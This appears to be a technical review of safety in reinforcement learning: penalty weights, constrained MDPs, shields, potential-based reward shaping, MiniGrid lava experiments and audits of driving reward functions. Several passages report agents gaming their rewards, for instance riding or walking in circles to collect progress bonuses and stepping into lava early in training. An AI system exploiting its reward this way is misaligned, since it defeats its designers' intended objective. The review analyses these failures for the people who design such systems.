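# Reward shaping and hierarchical policies for safety in reinforcement learning with many failure modes

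## Failure modes, shaped rewards and options

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Engineers have used it for board games, robots, driving systems and, more recently, language models.

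Most useful agents can go wrong in more than one way. A delivery robot on a city pavement may hit a pedestrian, fall down a flight of stairs or run out of battery in the middle of a road. Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way in which an agent's behaviour can be unsafe. Designers usually deal with several failure modes by breaking the problem into parts. They may add a term to the reward for each failure, build the agent from sub-policies or, as in many systems, do both. Sub-policies are smaller controllers that each handle part of the task or one kind of danger.

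### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a loop that runs in discrete time steps (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999, *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*). At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state. The delivery robot's state consists of its position, speed, battery charge and what its cameras have detected about people nearby. Its actions include moving forward, turning and stopping. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state, and the agent learns by changing this policy.

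The quantity that the agent learns to make large is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, where the expectation is needed because both the policy and the world can be random. The choice of γ matters for safety. With γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%. A robot that learns with γ = 0.9 can still learn to avoid a pedestrian two steps away, but a battery that will go flat in a hundred steps has almost no effect on what it learns.

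Suppose the designers give the robot 10 points for each parcel it delivers and no other reward. This is the base reward, which defines the task before anyone adds to it. The intended objective is everything the designers want, whether or not any reward expresses it. Here, they want the robot to deliver parcels without hurting anyone or falling down stairs. The robot learns to avoid stairs from the base reward alone, because it can't deliver any more parcels after a fall. The same is largely true of a flat battery. But the base reward includes no penalty for running into a pedestrian, and discounting makes quick deliveries worth more than slow ones, so the optimal policy may well push through a crowd.

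### Penalties, constraints and outside rules

The most direct repair is a penalty term, a negative reward for a failure. With one term for each failure mode the reward becomes

R′ = R − w₁·(hits a person) − w₂·(falls on stairs) − w₃·(battery flat)

where each bracket is 1 when the failure occurs and 0 otherwise. Everything now hangs on the weights. If they are too low the robot ignores the requirements, and if they are too high it may learn never to leave the depot.

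Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harder it becomes to find good penalty weights as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for three million steps at every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every weight satisfied it and many also gave good performance on the main task. When they added the terrain requirement, only two of 49 settings met both requirements and performed well on the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 settings did. Good weights may still exist, since the grid was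 coarse and a single agent per setting may have been unlucky, but the result suggests that an ordinary search may not find them. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also warns that good penalty coefficients are hard to find and do not guarantee that the requirement strictly holds.

A constraint deals with the same failure by setting a limit on its expected cost and keeping that cost separate from the reward. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Every failure mode k has its own cost function Cₖ, an expected total cost Jₖ(π) under the policy π, and a limit dₖ. With J(π) for the expected return, the problem is to

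maximise J(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k.

Roy and colleagues recommend a cost of 1 at every step where the failure occurs and 0 elsewhere. The designer can then state the limit as a rate, such as "battery flat in at most 1% of time steps", without knowing the scale of the reward.

A common way to solve a CMDP attaches a Lagrange multiplier λₖ to each cost. A multiplier works like a price. The algorithm trains the policy on R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − λ₃C₃, which has exactly the form of the penalised reward above, but it also adjusts the prices as it goes:

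λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Jₖ(π) − dₖ))

Here η is a small step size. While the robot hits people more often than the limit allows, the penalty for hitting them rises. Once collisions drop below the limit, that penalty falls, and the other penalties and the deliveries regain their influence. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, observe that a fixed penalty is the case η = 0. Their main complaint is that a weight sets how much performance to trade for safety, whereas a limit states a level that anyone can check afterwards. Lowering a weight relaxes the safety requirement just as raising a limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning.

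Suppose a robot can choose between two routes. The short one crosses a busy square, earns 10 points a trip and leads to a collision on 4% of trips. The long one earns 6 points a trip and never leads to a collision. The designers will accept collisions on at most 1% of trips. The best policy within that limit takes the short route on a quarter of trips and earns 7 points a trip on average, but no fixed penalty singles it out. With a penalty of w points per collision, the short route is worth 10 − 0.04w on average, so the robot always takes it when w is below 100 and never takes it when w is above 100. At exactly 100, the two routes are worth the same, and so is every mixture of them.

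A multiplier does reach 100, but then it keeps crossing that value. When it is below 100, the robot uses the square, collisions exceed the limit and the multiplier rises. When it is above 100, the robot goes round and the multiplier falls again. If the policy adapts at once, the robot uses the square for a quarter of its training, which is the correct share. However, the policy in place when training stops uses the square either always or never. This is consistent with the guarantee, cited in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), that the method converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, because real training runs end sooner. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such oscillation as intrinsic to the traditional methods and warns that it grows when a neural network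 supplies a separate multiplier for each state.

The example shows why one might want a multiplier for each state. The 1% risk is an average over trips, and every trip across the square still carries a 4% risk. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out that the standard constraint methods work differently but all treat safety as this kind of average, an expected cumulative cost.

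A designer can also enforce safety outside the reward and the learning objective by using a shield, a mechanism that blocks or replaces unsafe choices or makes them less likely. For example, when the robot stands within half a metre of a downward step, a software rule can remove "forward" from its available actions, whatever reward the move would have earned. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* that classical shields assume a precise safety specification and rely on a model of the environment. These requirements are reasonable for a staircase but not for a crowd, because nobody can write down how the people in it will move. Where such a rule is available, it works from the start of training, before the robot has had to learn anything by falling.

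### Shaping and penalties have different jobs

Reward shaping adds terms to the base reward to guide learning. A penalty has a quite different purpose, but it also adds numbers to the base reward, and authors often use the same word for both.

A robot that starts out moving at random will almost never deliver a parcel, so the base reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. A small bonus for each metre of progress towards the address speeds up learning, but the designers want the best policy to be the same with the bonus as without it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this holds when the bonus is the difference in a potential between successive states. A penalty for hitting people, on the other hand, has to change the best policy, because the best policy under the base reward is the wrong one.

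If training never ended, good shaping would make no difference to the result, because the robot would have found equally good behaviour anyway, but a penalty would still affect the result.

One reward function can contain both shaping rewards and penalties. The arena agent of Roy and colleagues received a small shaping reward for progress towards the goal and three penalties, so either could explain a poor run. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) separates the two by treating safety requirements as constraints and using shaping only for the target to reach and softer preferences about comfort. The shaping preserves the optimal policy of the constrained problem. This separation seems cleaner, because it makes clear that a safety term is meant to forbid something rather than to speed up learning.

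### Options, and two meanings of "hierarchical"

So far the robot has had one policy that picks one small action at a time. Researchers commonly divide the agent itself using options, which Sutton and colleagues defined by three parts. The start set, which they call the "initiation set", contains the states in which the option may begin. The internal policy chooses actions while the option runs. The stopping probability β(s) is the chance that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s. Their example is a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The option may begin only where the charger is within sight, the internal policy drives the robot to the charger, and the stopping probability is 1 when the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight.

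While following an option, the robot takes an action from the option's internal policy and arrives in a new state s′. The option then ends with probability β(s′); otherwise, the robot takes another action. Once the option ends, a high-level policy selects the next one from those whose start sets include the current state. Crossing a street may take 12 steps and a trip to the charger 300, so these high-level choices come at irregular intervals, which makes the problem a semi-Markov decision process. The return therefore discounts whatever follows an option of k steps by γᵏ instead of γ.

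The irregular timing makes the robot less safe because the high-level policy has no control between choices. If a child runs out while the robot is crossing, only the internal policy or the stopping rule can react. Sutton and colleagues allow options that time out after a set period, and they show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option midway than by letting it finish. Single actions also count as options that last one step, so the high-level policy can have "stop" as an option, but it can select it only when it next gets to choose.

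A hierarchical policy consists of a high-level policy and the sub-policies it chooses among. The same literature also uses "hierarchical" to describe rewards based on a priority order of requirements. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), for example, sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort, ranks them by importance and computes a reward from the ranking. An agent that learns from such a reward may have a single undivided policy. Conversely, a robot with separate options for crossing streets, climbing ramps and docking has a hierarchical policy even if nobody has decided whether a collision matters more than a flat battery.

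### Why several failure modes are harder than one

Failures differ in how often they happen and how much harm they do, and the worst are often the rarest. Suppose the robot's battery dies on one trip in 100 and the robot injures someone on one trip in 100,000. In 10,000 training trips, the battery will die about 100 times, but there is about a 90% chance that the robot will injure no one. If no injuries occur, giving them a heavier weight does not help, because there is nothing to apply the weight to.

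Experience on real streets leaves the same gap. A delivery robot in Tallinn reportedly ran a red light and collided with a city bus at a junction that, according to the maker, its robots had crossed successfully more than 4,000 times (Rhein-Zeitung, *Mehrere Verletzte*, 2026). Even 4,000 crossings without an accident would rule out only accident rates above roughly 1 in 1,300, at 95% confidence.

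The Tallinn accident also shows how avoiding one failure can cause another. The bus driver braked hard to avoid the robot, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. The driver was human, but a robot's designers face the same trade-off whenever a sudden stop protects whoever is in front and endangers someone else. Standing still can also be dangerous. The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train* describes how a delivery robot stalled on a railway line in Miami in January 2026 and a train crushed it. Its operator blamed a hardware fault, so no policy chose to stop there, but a policy that had learned to stop whenever in doubt could also stop on a track.

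Penalties can produce this kind of exchange even without an outside accident. Roy and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that negative rewards can teach an agent to end the episode (one run of the task) as soon as possible. If a robot is penalized for every second it spends near people, the quickest way to end the episode may be to fall down the stairs.

The conflict also affects the learning algorithm. Each cost has a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to reduce that cost, and two gradients can point in opposing directions. *BAP-SRL* (2026), a study of vehicles at mixed-traffic intersections, tracked the angle between the gradients of different safety constraints in a standard Lagrangian method and found that some pairs frequently opposed each other. When such gradients are added together, they partly cancel, and the policy improves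 little on either constraint. Multipliers change the weight of each gradient, but *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* notes that they do not explicitly resolve the conflict in direction. PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, removes from each gradient the part that opposes another.

Adding constraints can also keep an agent from learning its task. If the agent takes a long time to satisfy a constraint, that constraint's multiplier can grow large enough to make learning unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore rescaled the multipliers so that all the weights, including the one on the main reward, sum to one. But when many constraints were unmet, the main reward had almost no weight. A robot trained this way can satisfy its collision limit by never leaving the depot. To address this, Roy and colleagues made task success a constraint too.

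## What shaping can and cannot change in a grid with lava

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they added a bonus for progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it earned the bonus on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half. It could keep collecting the bonus without ever reaching the goal. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this failure prompted the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell.

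Their theorem identifies the bonuses that cannot spoil the best policy in this way. These bonuses cannot improve the best policy either, so if that policy is unsafe, adding them will not make it safe.

### Why a potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Circling stops paying if the agent gives back on the way out what it collected on the way in. Potential-based shaping achieves this with a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the base reward plus

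F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. The proof comes down to one sum. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and write Fₜ for the shaping reward on the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Together, the shaping rewards add this to the return:

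F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁

Inserting the definition of F gives

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁))

and multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁).

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term up to γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁). Only the two ends remain:

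γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). All policies start from the same state, so shaping shifts all their returns by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. A cyclist with this kind of bonus can still earn a positive amount on single steps of a circle, as Bahrpeyma points out, but riding more circles doesn't raise the total.

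Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, gives two common examples. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone may make the agent prefer a different route. A bonus on every step is worse, because the agent may put off finishing the task.

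If shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can only change how the agent learns it. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, shaping with Φ has the same effect on learning as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are good, so learning is faster when the guess is good and the agent doesn't have to unlearn it.

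### The potential must be zero where an episode ends

When an episode ends after a few steps, most of the final state's potential stays in the return as γⁿΦ(sₙ). With γ = 0.97 and ten steps, 74% of it remains. The agent's choices affect where and when the episode ends, so this term can favour one policy over another. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state, good or bad. The discounted shaping rewards of any completed episode then add up to −Φ(s₀).

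A check by Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, shows how easy this is to miss. Their test task has three states in a row. Going forward twice ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, worth 0.9 at the start with γ = 0.9. Staying put gives a reward of −0.1 each time. They tried four potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward, and going forward was the best policy every time. For a constant potential of 1, however, they report a value of 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the discounted potential of the terminal state, so they had evidently not set that potential to zero. This did not change the best policy for the four potentials they tried, but it would for a potential of −10 at the terminal state and zero elsewhere. Going forward would then be worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, which is worse than the −1 from staying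 put forever.

Under this rule, a designer cannot use a negative potential, such as −10, to keep an agent out of lava that ends the episode, because the potential there must be zero. If the designer keeps the −10 anyway, every death lowers the return by 10, discounted according to when it occurs. The −10 is then a penalty term, which can change which policy is best.

### Five kinds of training on a small grid

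Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how shaping affects an agent while it learns. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent has 324 steps to get from one corner of a 9×9 grid to the opposite one. A barrier with a single opening lies across the way, made of lava in LavaCrossing and of wall in SimpleCrossing. Each episode has a new map.

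Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × steps/324, so a quick arrival earns nearly 1 and a very late one about 0.1. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of 0, as does running out of time. The base reward therefore has no penalty for death, and an agent that dies loses only the goal reward it might still have earned.

The agent sees a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells and has no memory. It learns for three million steps with γ = 0.99, using PPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small updates. PPO relies on a critic, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The guarantee carries over to an agent with a limited view because the telescoping sum holds for every episode, although Ng and his co-authors stated their theorem for agents that see the whole state. Episodes that run out of time leave a remainder of at most about 4% of the largest potential.

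Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained some agents on the base reward alone and gave the others one of four additions:

- The straight-line potential is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start.
- The shortest-path potential is −b/B, where b is the number of steps on the shortest route around walls and lava, and B is that number at the start.
- A variant of the straight-line potential is lower by 0.118 on cells next to lava.
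- The progress-only bonus pays whenever the straight-line potential rises and charges nothing when it falls, like the bonus on the bicycle. It is the only one of the four that is not potential-based.

Both distance potentials equal −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. Each combination of task, view and reward had ten runs. The total was 160 runs, including a later follow-up.

The researchers pre-registered their main comparisons, fixing the conditions, measurements and statistical tests before the runs. Their main measure was the success rate averaged over all of training. They label everything else exploratory, including how often the agents died. The table gives the results for LavaCrossing. Deaths are the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

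| Added reward | Average success, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Average success, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.225 | 0.44 | 0.187 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.289 | 0.79 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.533 | 0.45 | 0.582 |
| Straight-line potential, lower next to lava | 0.47 | 0.563 | not run | not run |
| Progress-only bonus | 0.00 | 0.077 | not run | not run |

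The shortest-path potential beat the straight-line potential with both views (p = 0.014 and p = 0.010). It also beat the unshaped agent, although the result was barely significant with the wide view (p = 0.0499) and stronger with the narrow one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to success on LavaCrossing. All these comparisons were pre-registered.

The unshaped agent's failures explain why. It died in 61% of episodes in its first 50,000 steps, but it soon learned to avoid the lava. By the end of training it died in under 2% of episodes and ran out of time in 22%, usually without crossing the line. Its remaining problem was therefore to find the opening. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, while the straight-line potential rises towards the goal even where lava blocks the way.

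To provide this help, someone must know the map and compute the shortest path. The agent never sees the whole map, but it gets some of the map's information through the reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar acknowledge that they did not separate the value of this information from that of shaping. They also cite a drone study in which using a path-based distance raised the success rate at 9 metres per second from 0% to 43.75%, although the study's reward was not exactly potential-based.

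Shaping can also slow learning. On SimpleCrossing with the narrow view, average success fell from 0.94 without shaping to 0.82 with the straight-line potential in a pre-registered comparison (p = 0.002). The unshaped agent already did well there, so shaping had little room to improve it. The researchers also found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less.

### Why stepping into lava earns a bonus

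With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal stands in a state with Φ = −0.5. If it steps into lava, it arrives in a terminal state with a potential of zero and receives

F = 0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5.

The best possible step towards the goal reduces the distance by one cell and earns an immediate bonus of about +0.12. The worst possible action therefore earns about four times as much.

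The advantage disappears over a whole episode. From the halfway point, the discounted shaping rewards still to come add up to 0.5 whatever the agent does. If it walks to the goal, it receives them over several steps. If it stands still, it receives 0.005 per step, and the discounted sum approaches 0.5. If it steps into lava, it receives the whole 0.5 at once. Only walking to the goal also earns the task reward, so stepping into lava is never optimal.

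An agent has not yet learned this at the start of training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping would cancel out of PPO's learning signal if the critic already accounted for the potential. An untrained critic does not, so the step into lava looks like a large, unexpected gain. They therefore predicted more deaths early in training, and the death rates fit the prediction. With the wide view, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53% of early episodes, against 22.5% without shaping. With the narrow view, the rates were 58% and 19%. Agents with the shortest-path potential died more often than unshaped agents but less often than those with the straight-line potential, probably because the shortest-path potential led them around the lava instead of up to it.

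In a simulator, these deaths only use computing time. For the delivery robot, each one would be a fall down the stairs, and a guarantee about the final policy would not protect the robot during training.

Lowering the potential next to lava did not help. Average success barely changed (0.47 against 0.45), and early deaths rose slightly. Such a term should not be expected to help much, because the shaping rewards form a telescoping sum. An agent loses about 0.118 when it moves next to lava and gets it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The lowered potential therefore makes the fatal step about 0.118 more rewarding. The potential is also lowered in the opening, the only way through, because there is lava beside it.

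Raising the whole potential might work better. If the designer adds 1 to the potential everywhere except at terminal states, the halfway point has a potential of +0.5, and stepping into lava from there gives a shaping reward of −0.5 instead of +0.5. The ranking of policies stays the same, apart from the small remainder in episodes that run out of time. However, the last step into the goal also gets a shaping penalty of almost 1, which offsets much of the goal reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) limits this problem by keeping the potential between 0 and 0.9 in tasks where the goal reward is 1, so that the total reward for the last step is always positive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a raised potential only on the grid with walls, so whether it would reduce early deaths in lava is an open question.

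### Agents that go round in circles

All 20 runs with the progress-only bonus failed, ten on each task. In nearly every episode the trained agents went round in loops until time ran out.

The arithmetic is the same as for the bicycle. The agent can step forward, turn round with two turns, step back, and turn round again. These six actions return it to where it began and earn up to 0.118. Repeated forever with γ = 0.99, they are worth about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. In the potential-based version, the return step cancels nearly all the shaping reward from the step forward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered this comparison. Both rewards use the same distance to the same goal, so the comparison shows the effect of the form alone.

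These agents also had the lowest early death rate in lava, under 8%, because they rarely went anywhere. Judging the four additions by deaths alone would therefore favor the one whose agents never learned the task.

Some loops appeared under potential-based shaping too. On SimpleCrossing with the narrow view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten unshaped runs did. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than one that reached the goal (about 2.1). The likely cause is that when the agent stands still, its potential does not change, but the discount in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves a bonus of 0.01 × b/B on every step. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bonuses balance out in the discounted return, but PPO learns from individual rewards and short stretches of them, after normalisation has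 rescaled them.

To test this explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential, which turns the small bonus for standing still into a small cost. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to estimate the potential from such a small view, or that normalisation may distort the scale of the shaping rewards, but they tested neither. The follow-up is exploratory because they designed it after seeing the first results, and with ten runs per condition its results are only suggestive. The whole study used one PPO configuration on two small grids.

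### Potentials that change during training

The proof assumes that Φ stays fixed, but many recent methods improve the potential while the agent learns. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. On the step from time t to time t + 1, the shaping reward must use the old version of the potential for the state that the agent leaves and the new version for the state where it arrives:

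F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The next step starts in s′ and subtracts the same number, Φₜ₊₁(s′), so the terms cancel as before. The zero rule removes the final state's term, leaving only −Φ₀(s₀). If a program used the new version of Φ for both states, the terms would no longer match from one step to the next.

According to Bahrpeyma's review, this result holds for a potential that changes on a fixed schedule. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored experience, the proof covers only a much larger process whose states include the learner itself, and he argues that one should not claim invariance for the original task. He also describes a method that Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015, which learns a potential from advice during training. Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that this method can change the optimal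 policy.

Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again, but the stored shaping rewards come from old versions of the potential. If the program updates only the arrival term, the sum no longer telescopes. If it recomputes both terms with the latest version, each stored step has a valid shaping reward for a fixed potential, but that potential changes again at the next update. If it leaves the rewards unchanged, the terms match along the original episode, but the critic learns from a mixture of versions. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works best.

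Müller and Kudenko's method raises this question. A small vision-language model judges which of two images is closer to the goal. They train a potential on these judgements, retrain it as learning goes on and recompute the stored shaping rewards each time. They cite the 2012 result for their guarantee. Bahrpeyma leaves their claim open because the description of the method doesn't make clear how the recomputation works. The most natural reading is that it recomputes both terms. If so, every version of the potential preserves the optimal policies, and a wrong judgement by the vision-language model can't make a bad policy optimal. But there is no proof that the agent still reaches an optimal policy while the potential keeps changing.

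Hounwanou and colleagues have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one. They prove that these scores, used as a potential, can be wrong at any state without changing the optimal policies. However, their algorithm scores the states before and after each step, s and s′, under the old subgoal, even when the step completes it. When an agent picks up a key, for example, its progress on "get the key" may be 1, while its progress on "open the door" is 0.1. The step ends with a score of 1 and the next step starts from 0.1, so 0.9 remains in the sum of the shaping rewards. This acts as a one-time bonus for getting the key, which can change the preferred route. If a revised plan can include the same subgoal again, the agent might collect the bonus more than once.

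The three-state check could not have revealed this, because its potentials depend only on the state. The sum telescopes again if the program scores s′ under the new subgoal. But then completing a subgoal usually lowers the potential, so the score should also count the subgoals already completed.

### A requirement that the base reward lacks

These conditions all keep the best policy the same. Suppose the best policy is unsafe. An agent can reach its goal by a short route of 10 steps, with a 5% chance of death at step 5, or by a long route of 40 steps with no risk of death. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, death gives 0, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.97.

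The short route is worth 0.95 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.70 and the long one 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30, so the optimal policy takes the short route even though the agent dies one time in 20. The only penalty for dying is missing the goal, and a 5% chance of that reduces the expected return less than thirty extra steps of delay.

Potential-based shaping changes these values to 0.70 − Φ(s₀) and 0.30 − Φ(s₀), so the gap remains 0.40. Even an extreme potential leaves the gap unchanged. If the state just before the dangerous step has a potential of −100 and every other state has a potential of zero, the agent loses 97 when it enters that state and gains 100 when it leaves one step later. Discounted by one step, that gain is worth 97, so the two cancel exactly, whether the agent survives the step or dies.

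The sum of several potentials is itself a potential, so the same limit applies no matter how many dangers a designer wants to cover. It also applies to a potential built from ranked requirements. A recovery policy is a sub-policy that steers an agent back to safety. Potential-based shaping inside it can speed up learning to recover, but the base reward still has to define what counts as safe.

A large enough penalty for death changes the order. If death subtracts w points, the short route is worth 0.70 − 0.05 × 0.97⁵ × w, which falls below 0.30 once w exceeds about 9.4. The penalty has to be more than nine times the goal reward because the agent receives it on only one trip in 20.

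The necessary penalty also depends on the discount factor, which designers often choose for other reasons. With γ = 0.99, the delay matters less and a penalty of just over 4 is enough. Above roughly γ = 0.998, the agent takes the safe route even without a penalty. A penalty of 5 therefore produces a safe agent with γ = 0.99 but an unsafe one with γ = 0.97.

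## Driving and racing agents trained on a sum of penalties

Designers of driving agents usually start from a reward for progress and add a penalty for each failure mode, such as hitting something, leaving the lane or running a red light. The agent learns only from the total, so the right weight for one penalty depends on the others.

### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus six from respected autonomous driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten papers for closer study and contacted the researchers who wrote them, because most of the papers left out details such as the time limit or the length of a time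 step.

They applied eight checks to reward functions. A function that fails any of the first four has a fault, but failing any of the last four is only a warning that it may have one.

| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
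| Preference order | A clearly worse trip has the higher return | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays at crash rates that people would not accept | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | Trained agents earn reward through unwanted behaviour | No severe case, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms penalise the same harm | No count |
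| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent drove well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task definition | 9 of 10 failed |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight and overtaking, and a penalty for changing lanes. A lane change harms nobody in itself, and the penalty gives the car a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and his co-authors advise designers to reward outcomes instead of ways of achieving them. In the mild loophole, a racing agent missed the fastest line because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

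The second check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those the car that crashed had the higher return. One of the seven was about a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody.

In 2019, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published a reward function for driving through a simulated roundabout. The car earns up to 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10 points once, so two tenths of a second at the best speed offset a crash. Knox and colleagues put the return at 601.5 for a car that crashes halfway and −50 for one that stays parked. A completed trip earns 1,225, so the agent still has a reason to avoid crashing, but it would earn more by setting off than by staying parked even if it were certain to crash halfway.

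### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

A reward function can rank individual outcomes correctly and still give dangerous driving a higher average score than staying parked. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example with 10 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points per trip, more than the parked car gets.

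The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the two are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the undiscounted return. Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

For every crash there are then p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. Multiplying this total by the length of a trip gives the distance driven per crash.

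One of the two reward functions that passed the second check is for crossing an intersection. Isele and co-authors gave the car 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second limit returns −1. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than standing still if the car's probability of crossing safely is above p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835, which means it crashes on fewer than 16.5% of crossings. If a full crossing is about 20 metres, a 16.5% crash rate is one crash every 0.11 km.

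The small penalty per time step greatly raises the break-even crash rate, which would be 9.1% without it because standing still would lose no points. The same paper allows 60 seconds at intersections where the view is blocked. Standing still then loses 3 points, and if the other returns stay the same, driving has the higher expected return up to a crash rate of about 35%. The time penalty and the time limit together nearly quadruple the risk that the car should accept, although neither has anything to do with collisions.

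The other function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a break-even point of one crash every 1.02 km. (The survey's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and the 1.02 km follows from that value.) Knox and his co-authors estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 travel per police-reported crash, and a car at the break-even point would crash about 2,000 times as often. The estimate is rough, since it applies a 37-fold risk for alcohol to average figures for the age group, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

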